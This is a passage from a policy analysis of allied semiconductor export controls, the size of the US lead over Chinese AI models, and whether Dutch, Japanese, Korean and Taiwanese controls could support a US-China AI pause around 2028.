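| Taiwan | Refuse to make advanced AI chips for China | Count processors and install devices that report their location |

Some export restrictions would continue under a deal. Barnett wants controls on chipmaking equipment to keep chip production concentrated, and would let production spread only to places likely to accept inspection. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, China could qualify to buy advanced chips, but would lose access if it broke the rules.

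Letting ASML and Tokyo Electron service chipmaking machines in China might even become more valuable to Washington than banning it. What their engineers see inside Chinese factories would help inspectors estimate output, and a US law that drove the engineers out would lose that information. But Beijing might object to foreign engineers reporting what they see, and China would have to admit official inspectors anyway to account for the chips it makes itself.

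Advocates of a deal have given little thought to what the four governments would want in return. Barnett assumes that the United States and China could each bring in their allies, but warns that this will become harder if countries align less clearly with either power. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China. The council might later add states with leverage over AI development, which all four countries have, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep it small so that it can act faster. Kokotajlo wants to consult other countries from the start, but admits that the *AI 2040* scenario skips over how much power they would get. The decision would be especially awkward for Taiwan, because China would want to verify TSMC's output and Taipei would be reluctant to admit inspectors from a government that claims the island.

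### Would controls bring China to the table?

Defenders of allied controls can reply that without the controls, China would have no reason to negotiate. Kokotajlo's own account partly supports this. He expects Beijing to want a deal when it realises that it cannot catch up, and the main obstacle to catching up is a shortage of compute. If ASML could sell China EUV machines, Chinese leaders would have more reason to wait.

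The record since 2022 gives this reply little support. Four years of controls have produced no agreement to slow AI, and China has responded largely by building its own supply chain. The Cairo Review predicts that continued isolation will lead to confrontation rather than make China accept an American bargain. But the record is a poor test of whether controls can push China into a deal, since the controls leaked and Washington never offered China a slowdown that both sides could verify.

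Controls could also be used in bargaining. Friedman, who rejects Plan A, thinks it could be worth offering China conditional relief from them. Washington could not offer all of that relief alone, because ASML also needs Dutch permission to export its most advanced machines. The allies would have to agree to keep their controls until the right moment and then loosen them.

Easing export controls on finished chips would suit a deal better than easing them on chipmaking equipment. Inspectors can count TSMC's chips and trace them to a data centre, whereas new machines would help China make chips that inspectors would not count. Taiwan and South Korea would gain customers, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would keep losing sales under the deal. However, China might not want the chips enough to make concessions. According to Brookings, it limited imports of H200s to protect its drive for self-reliance.

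Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might not need an international agreement in the short term if strong chip controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. Washington could then regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that the work would move elsewhere. Kokotajlo would now start with domestic rules, which he thinks would also make a deal with China more likely. But until there was a deal, an American slowdown would depend on allied controls to hold China back.

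## How much of the US lead depends on allied controls

Those who want Washington to compel its allies and those who want it to work with them both assume that allied controls account for much of the American lead. Advocates of a deal with China often doubt this, because Chinese models have stayed close to American ones through four years of controls. The disagreement is partly about how big the lead is and partly about where China gets its compute, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can block some of its sources but not others.

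### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

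Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, upset these estimates in July with its model Kimi K3. In tests by the evaluator Arena, the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in a US lead of 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

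How much of the gap Kimi K3 closed depends on the index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, using early results. Artificial Analysis chooses its own weights and gives 58% to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. Epoch AI instead estimates how hard each test is from the scores themselves, with a formula that psychologists developed for exams:

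P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the share of a test that a model gets right, θ is the model's ability and b is the test's difficulty. The slope a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises that score to 73%. But if the test's difficulty is four units below the model's ability, the same improvement raises the score only from 98% to 99%.

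Small percentage gaps can therefore hide large differences in ability, and many headlines about China catching up use percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6%, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% for October. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) shows that the choice of method alone can change the measured gap from 1.4% to 6.8%. It also finds that developers overstate their own models' scores by about five percentage points, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

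The gap was much wider in hacking tests by the British and American governments. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so with about 20 of the flaws. These results are preliminary, but governments particularly worry about AI's hacking ability.

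For a pause, it is more useful to know how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 tried to forecast this for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. If their own recent trends continue, Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.AI would match it in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the announcement. If the trend for Chinese models as a whole continues, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

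Those dates now look early, at least for Z.AI. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but may delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if GLM-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, a launch at the end of March 2027 would come almost a year after it. Ahmed reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

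Release dates also understate the lead, because developers use their models before selling them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Allowing for this, six to ten months seems a reasonable estimate of the US lead in late 2026. It could reach twelve months by 2028.

### Why nine times the compute buys less than a year

The American advantage in compute is far larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one and argues that this is the real American edge. As AI systems take over research, a country with more chips can run more of them and more of their experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated a ratio of five to one for 2025. The two estimates may count different things, so the difference between them does not show that China fell behind that quickly.

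A rough calculation converts this advantage into time. Suppose China's compute doubles each year and better algorithms make each chip three times as useful, the slower of the rates that Barnett cites. China's effective compute, which counts both improvements, then grows sixfold a year. At that pace it needs about 15 months to make up a ninefold shortage:

12 × ln 9 / ln 6 ≈ 14.7 months

Yet Chinese models trail American ones by well under a year, partly because American companies divide their chips among competing projects. Chinese developers also get more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, and developers with so much less to spend have a strong reason to find methods that need less compute. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, released in November, matches models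 three to four times its size.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from American sources, such as smuggled chips and answers from American models. They think a government planning a slowdown should estimate how large the gap would become if the United States slowed, instead of relying on today's gap. Allied controls mainly limit the chips China can make for itself, while most of what China takes from the United States passes through parties other than the allies.

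### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projected Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This drop doesn't necessarily mean Huawei would make fewer chips, since the percentage would also halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same. The figures also exclude other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and the foreign chips that China already owns.

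Since then, Huawei has moved the training version of its Ascend 960 chip forward by nine months, but it admits that it cannot meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the country's AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*), but that market has too few chips.

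Many of the processors SMIC makes for Huawei don't work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield for the Ascend 910C, the share of chips that work, had reached about 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. If that figure applied to single pieces of silicon of 665 square millimetres, it would imply about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 58% of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's 2026 design would work. SMIC's yields are probably higher now, because it has had almost two years to improve them.

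Until late 2024, Huawei also used front companies to order processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan. CSIS put the total at more than two million pieces and SemiAnalysis at 2.9 million. Each processor needs two pieces, so that was enough for roughly 1 million to 1.5 million processors. Huawei's output in 2025 therefore overstated how much SMIC could produce alone.

**Memory.** SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had access to about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, bought mostly from Samsung before controls tightened. That is enough for 1.6 million processors at eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 more processors.

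CXMT may have missed even that target. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026, although CXMT was having a record year with ordinary memory. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it. Estimates of Huawei's production in 2027 will be unreliable until the source is known, because old stocks would run out, but a new Chinese production line could keep growing.

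Export bans can't remove the immersion DUV lithography machines that Chinese factories already own. ASML sold China about €8 billion worth of machines in 2025. If immersion machines made up two-thirds of that and cost €70 million each, China bought about 75 that year alone.

China is also developing its own machines. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, but factories often need a year or more to make a new machine reliable. In December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A Chinese EUV machine is therefore unlikely to affect a pause in 2028, but Chinese immersion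 machines might replace a few of ASML's.

Allied controls clearly hold back all three kinds of production, though how much China would make without them is harder to estimate. Anthropic points out that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the 2022 controls, so dropping the controls would not end its push for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group thinks China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain by itself. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic's is about 2028 and Rhodium Group's is about the 2030s.

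### Anthropic's claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3, describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind because Washington left the existing loopholes open or relaxed its controls.

Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute grows over time, because developers can use better models to build the next ones. It thinks the United States would already have a commanding lead if Chinese developers had not found ways around the controls. Its evidence includes complaints from Chinese executives about the shortage of chips. One described the effect of supplying American chips to China as "huge, really huge".

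Anthropic proposes closing the loopholes on smuggled chips, overseas data centres and chipmaking equipment, and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. The four allied governments would carry out much of the equipment controls but very little of the rest. The paper discusses equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only in general terms and does not estimate how much of the 12-to-24-month lead would come from controlling them.

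A figure Anthropic cites suggests that chip controls would not be enough for a lead of 12 months or more. The figure comes from a study estimating that, with stricter limits on China's use of American compute, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China. Parrack puts the present ratio at nine. If China's effective compute grows sixfold a year, going from nine to 11 adds little more than a month to the lead. The comparison is crude because the two ratios come from different studies, but a lead of 12 months or more would have to come largely from ending distillation and from the slower progress that follows a long shortage of chips.

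Anthropic also has money at stake, since stricter controls would hurt its Chinese competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion, and is winning the AI race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive has since called for slower progress, which suggests that the company cares about more than sales. But an industry-wide slowdown would hurt the leading company less than its rivals.

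Other forecasters expect a much smaller lead. Rhodium Group wrote in 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Mythos within months. In July, scaling01 fitted trends to two indexes. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index and thinks even it understates the gap, because American companies were holding back their strongest models.

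Events since the summer have favoured Anthropic. American companies have made distillation harder, the US government has restricted overseas data centres, and *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, in The Information, describes Chinese developers in serious trouble for both reasons. If the pressure lasts, a 12-month US lead looks attainable, but I see no good evidence yet for a 24-month one.

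### What the four governments cannot stop

Once TSMC has made a chip and Nvidia has sold it, the four governments have little control over where it goes. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. An H100 chip cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 of them. The servers would contain fewer chips than that, because their price also covers other parts, but there could still be enough to train a leading model.

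Chinese companies can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so the practice was legal. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate did not act.

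The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

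The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several sites. Operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close an indirect route.

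The US effort to limit Chinese companies' access to overseas compute seems to be working already. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% in less than a month, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. However, Washington can still grant licences, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the US government's legal claims about existing data centres contestable.

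A developer can distill an American model without many chips or any smuggling. It needs only accounts with the American company, often thousands under false names. The developer can copy the American model's answers and also use that model to grade its own model's work. Only the American companies can detect and block these accounts. Their safeguards have become effective enough to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which suggests that distillation had been helping Chinese developers a good deal.

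A pause would leave Chinese developers fewer new advances to copy, as mtslive also argues in *America First*. But a developer several months behind would still have plenty to copy. A government that let its companies keep serving customers during a pause would also have to keep blocking distillation.

If China stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, allied export controls would help only by making it harder to run the model for many users. The November rule removed model weights from the US export control list, but the licence requirement was unlikely to prevent theft.

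| How China gets ahead | Who can stop it | What the four governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Making its own chips | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the US | Withhold machines, servicing and HBM |
| Ordering from TSMC through front companies | Taiwan, TSMC and the US | Check who is behind each order |
| Smuggling finished chips | The US and countries on the route | Search shipments at their own ports |
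| Renting overseas data centres | The US and host countries such as Malaysia | Very little |
| Distillation | American AI companies | Nothing |
| Stealing weights | American AI companies and security agencies | Share intelligence |

### A nine-month pause with weak and strong controls

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and stops improving its AI for nine months. Under weak controls, China's compute doubles in a year. Under strong controls, South Korea and the other suppliers cut off China's HBM, and the Netherlands and Japan stop servicing its chipmaking equipment, so China's compute grows by only 20% a year. In both cases, China's algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

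Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6 a year under weak controls and 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 under strong ones. Growth compounds, so the speeds must be compared using logarithms:

ln 3.6 / ln 6 ≈ 0.71

Under strong controls, China therefore moves at 71% of its usual pace. In nine months it makes 6.4 months of progress instead of nine, so the United States restarts with a lead of 5.6 months instead of three, a gain of 2.6 months.

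The table varies the assumptions. In one case, smuggled chips and rented data centres raise China's growth in compute from 20% to 60% despite the cut-off. In others, China's algorithms improve at half their usual rate (measured in logarithms) because there are no new American advances to copy. The last column starts from a US lead of seven months, the average gap since 2023. A negative number means China is ahead when the pause ends.

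| Assumptions | China's progress in 9 months | Left of a 12-month lead | Left of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 9.0 months | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Strong controls | 6.4 months | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Strong controls, with smuggling and renting | 7.9 months | 4.1 | −0.9 |
| Weak controls, fewer advances to copy | 6.2 months | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong controls, fewer advances to copy | 3.7 months | 8.3 | 3.3 |

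The size of the US lead at the start matters most. Each month of error in that estimate changes the result by a month, and the measured lead has ranged from four to 14 months. If the lead is only four months, strong controls cannot make a pause work unless China also loses most of what it borrows from the United States. Losing American advances to copy would matter about as much as the cut-off. Smuggling and renting would undo more than half of the cut-off's effect.

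China could also pool its chips, an objection Parrack considers. If Beijing doubled its leading developer's compute by taking chips from the others, that developer would immediately gain the equivalent of 4.6 months. Even with strong controls, less than a month of a 12-month lead would remain. The model is simple, and real progress would come in jumps as new models finished training, but it is hard to find plausible numbers that make allied controls decisive in the nine-month pause alone.

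Allied controls do more if they start earlier. The US lead grows by 3.4 months for each year that China moves at 71% of its usual pace while the United States continues at full speed. A cut-off that took full effect a year before the pause would extend a 12-month lead to more than 15 months, and nine months would remain when the pause ended. For a pause in 2028, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to impose their strictest controls by 2027.

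## How the Netherlands and Japan have cooperated since 2018

The Netherlands and Japan would have to tighten their controls within about a year to be ready for a pause in 2028. Washington has been asking for tighter controls since 2018. The two governments have usually agreed to much of what it wanted on new machines, after delays of four to eleven months. They have agreed to much less on servicing the machines China already owns, although the United States barred Americans from doing that work for advanced Chinese factories more than four years ago.

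### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which news reports identified as SMIC. Washington wanted to stop the sale but had no formal way to make ASML cancel it, as van Gerven explained in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*. The rule that now brings whole chipmaking machines under US control did not exist yet. American officials could appeal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers exports with military uses, but the decision was up to the Dutch government.

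US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to block ASML's chip-equipment sale to China. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also lobbied the Dutch, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* first revealed. ASML's export licence expired on 30 June 2019, before the company had shipped anything, and the Dutch government did not renew it. White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report when he visited in July, according to Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China*. The licence had already lapsed by then, so the report cannot have caused that, though it may have helped to prevent a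 new licence. NL Times (2020) reported that ASML was still waiting for a replacement in January 2020.

The US government got what it wanted in well under a year. The Dutch government never had to announce a ban, which gave China less to retaliate against, and ASML could sell its EUV machines to other chipmakers instead. The Dutch government made the decision, although Fortune (2024) attributed the outcome to "U.S. rules imposed in 2019". The episode is evidence that quiet persuasion can work when an ally gives up only a small part of its trade.

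### The understanding of January 2023

The United States next asked the Netherlands and Japan for a larger concession. In October 2022 it restricted what its own toolmakers could sell to advanced Chinese factories. Unless the two allies did the same, ASML and Tokyo Electron could take some of the business the American companies lost. The American rules also went beyond what the Wassenaar members had agreed, as Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) points out, so each ally needed new national rules. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof recalled in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration "pushed very hard".

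The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to limit chip-related exports to China when their talks in Washington ended on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reports that the three governments did not plan to announce the agreement, and that people familiar with the talks expected the legal work to take months.

Japan finished first. Its trade ministry issued the new rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to a CSIS translation. They require export licences for 23 categories of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. The plan Japan announced that spring covered all immersion lithography machines, according to the Taipei Times (2023), while the Dutch controls began with ASML's more advanced models. Broader coverage was easier for Japan because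 Nikon sells far fewer immersion machines than ASML. Japan's rules formally apply to every destination, so Japan could tighten controls without naming China.

The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. ASML had licences to keep shipping some of these until the end of the year. The Dutch government partly revoked those licences shortly before they ran out, after American officials asked for the shipments to stop earlier.

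Japan brought its controls into force 289 days after the American rules of 7 October 2022, and the Netherlands did so after 329 days. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days, or 240 with an extension. Counting from the January 2023 agreement instead, Japan took 177 days and the Netherlands 217. Both would have missed the 150-day deadline and met the 240-day one, but only because they had already agreed on what to do.

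### Tightening controls to keep control

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of two slightly older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. ASML then needed US permission to export these Dutch-built machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models, and ASML went back to applying for Dutch licences.

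The Dutch government regained authority over its exports by adopting a control similar to the American one. The MATCH Act relies on the same reaction.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had also warned allies that they might use the foreign direct product rule against companies that kept giving China access to advanced equipment. When Washington expanded the rule in December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they already had controls of their own. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for more measuring and inspection equipment, starting on 1 April. A week later, Schoof described the Netherlands and Japan as "aligned" on China.

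Japan has also added controls, in four rounds between July 2023 and February 2026, according to Ryuta Hamamoto, who runs the Japanese company TIMEWELL. The additions in 2025 included advanced processors and the coolers used in quantum computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. Japan also put 42 Chinese companies on a list of buyers that need closer checks, and China warned that trade could suffer. Much of this concerns weapons and quantum computing, so it adds less to the controls on chip factories than the number of rounds might suggest. Hamamoto found no further change by early November 2026.

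| What Washington did | What the ally did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbied against an EUV sale from late 2018 | The Netherlands let the licence lapse on 30 June 2019 | 6 to 9 months |
| Restricted its own toolmakers, October 2022 | Japan required licences for 23 categories, July 2023 | 9½ months |
| The same | The Netherlands required licences for newer immersion machines, September 2023 | 11 months |
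| Claimed authority over two older immersion models, October 2023 | The Netherlands took over the licensing, September 2024 | Nearly 11 months |
| Extended its rules to more equipment, December 2024 | The Netherlands added measuring and inspection tools, April 2025 | 4 months |
| Barred Americans from servicing advanced factories, October 2022 | Neither ally has fully matched the ban | 50 months so far |

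The four-month response in 2025 was the quickest, but Dutch officials expected it to affect few exports. Nine to eleven months is a better guide for controls that cost companies substantial sales. On that schedule, a request in January 2027 would produce new controls between October and December, barely in time for a pause in 2028.

### Why servicing has been harder

In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls, Fortune reported. Washington has not secured the general ban it wanted. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan still have different rules on maintenance, and American companies generally face the strictest, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

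A ban on a new machine costs ASML one sale, which it can often make up elsewhere. A servicing ban would end ASML's yearly income from machines already in China and force it to break contracts. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's Chinese service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which is fairly modest for the company. TrendForce reports that Tokyo Electron earned ¥626 billion worldwide from parts, maintenance and modifications in the year to March 2026, but that figure does not show how much came from China.

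A servicing ban is also more likely to provoke retaliation because it would hurt Chinese factories quickly. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic consequences if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately feared that China would cut off minerals needed for cars. In 2026 China adopted decrees under which, according to IO+, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying a US servicing ban.

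### What China bought in the meantime

China used the delay in 2023 to buy lithography machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third, when the Dutch rules took effect. ASML sold about €5.3 billion of machines in each of those quarters, so its sales to China rose from roughly €0.4 billion to €2.4 billion.

Chinese customs data show a similar rush. China imported almost $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, about 70% more than in the same months of 2022, the Financial Times reported. In November, with the last of ASML's licences about to run out, China imported about $760 million of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, more than ten times as much as a year earlier.

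ASML's annual sales in China show what happened after the controls took effect. The figures up to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports and include servicing. The 2025 figure is an estimate based on NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), which puts ASML's Chinese revenue over three years at €27 billion. The 2026 figures combine ASML's July forecast of total sales with its estimate that about 20% will come from China.

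| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €10.9 billion | €1.8 billion | 17% |
| 2019 | €11.8 billion | €1.4 billion | 12% |
| 2020 | €14.0 billion | €2.3 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | €18.6 billion | €2.7 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
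| 2025 | €32.7 billion | About €9.5 billion | About 29% |
| 2026 (forecast) | €43–45 billion | €8.6–9.0 billion | About 20% |

(TrendForce gives China 33% of ASML's total revenue in 2025, but that appears to be its share of machine sales alone.)

China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since 2024, mainly because ASML now sells much more to customers elsewhere. Its sales to China in euros should still be about three times as large in 2026 as in 2022, before the Dutch controls on immersion machines.

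Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said at the time that it was mostly filling Chinese orders placed in 2021 and 2022, which it could get to sooner because other customers had postponed theirs. Many of the machines went to factories making simple chips for cars and appliances.

The delay probably did less damage than the narrow scope of the controls. ASML's sales to China were €4.4 billion higher in 2023 than in 2022. If China had spent the whole increase on immersion machines at €70 million each, it would have bought about 60. In 2024 and 2025, with the Dutch controls in force, ASML sold China another €19.7 billion of machines and services, most of which the Netherlands still allowed. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. An immediate Dutch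 response in October 2022 would have kept some advanced machines out of China, but it would not have stopped most of these purchases unless the rules had also covered more models.

Tokyo Electron's sales followed a similar course. China provided about a quarter of its revenue in the year to March 2023, 44% the following year and 34.1% in the year to March 2026. The five largest Japanese toolmakers together sold 10% less to China in the year to March 2026, their first decline, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited in *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026). Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper that published the article, linked the fall to the curbs in its headline, but Nikkei attributed it to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. If the fall continues, Japanese companies will have fewer sales to lose from stricter controls, but the controls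 will also deny China less equipment.

### Nexperia and rare earths

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. The timing made this look like a warning to all three countries, though China did not say it was retaliating.

The Netherlands fared much worse in 2025 with Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. On 30 September, a day after Washington issued its rule on companies half owned by listed firms, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. The minister feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have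 to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption from US controls. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce, Washington postponed its ownership rule and China started allowing some chip exports. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

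The dispute showed the Dutch government how quickly China could cause shortages across Europe over a little-known company. But it was about who controlled that company, so it is not evidence of how China would respond to a ban on servicing.

The rest of Europe learned a similar lesson from China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Beijing introduced the controls in 2025 in response to American trade measures, but they also hit European companies. China then suspended its latest restrictions for a year as part of the truce. The Council of the EU (2025) reported that European trade ministers decided this did not remove the underlying vulnerability. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that if Washington makes ASML stop servicing its machines in China, Beijing will be ready to punish the Netherlands to discourage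 other countries from siding too closely with the United States.

### Chinese pressure on Japan

Japan's latest quarrel with China began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China has since restricted exports to Japan of dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 it put 20 more Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026). Companies cannot export dual-use products to organisations on the first list, and exports to those on the second get extra scrutiny. Beijing gave Japan's "re-militarization" and supposed nuclear ambitions as its reasons, according to *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (闫, 2026).

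The dispute reached the chip industry directly in September. Importers of dichlorosilane from Japan now have to pay Chinese customs a cash deposit of up to 99.2% while an investigation into unfairly low prices continues, a measure Tokyo has protested. Chipmakers use this gas to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the purest grades, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026).

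The deposit is a strange way to punish Japan, since it also raises costs for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may have judged that Chinese producers could supply enough of the gas, or that helping them was worth the expense. In either case, Japan would face much of the Chinese pressure of 2025 and 2026 even if it let Tokyo Electron sell freely to China. Fear of Chinese retaliation is therefore a weaker reason for refusing Washington, though China could still do more harm, particularly by restricting minerals.

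### The Dutch revolt against the MATCH Act

The Netherlands made its earlier concessions mostly in private, but since April 2026 it has publicly fought the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, and told reporters that export controls work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction". Diplomats and members of the Dutch royal family also lobbied, according to Reiners. The Dutch government was still willing to work with Washington if it could choose the terms, and also in June it joined a US-led chip pact, apparently Pax Silica.

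The bill's chances improved in November, so Sjoerdsma spoke more bluntly. On 26 November the minister told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", as Quell reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. If Congress passed the bill, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and discuss possible countermeasures with the European Union, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Ma in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026).

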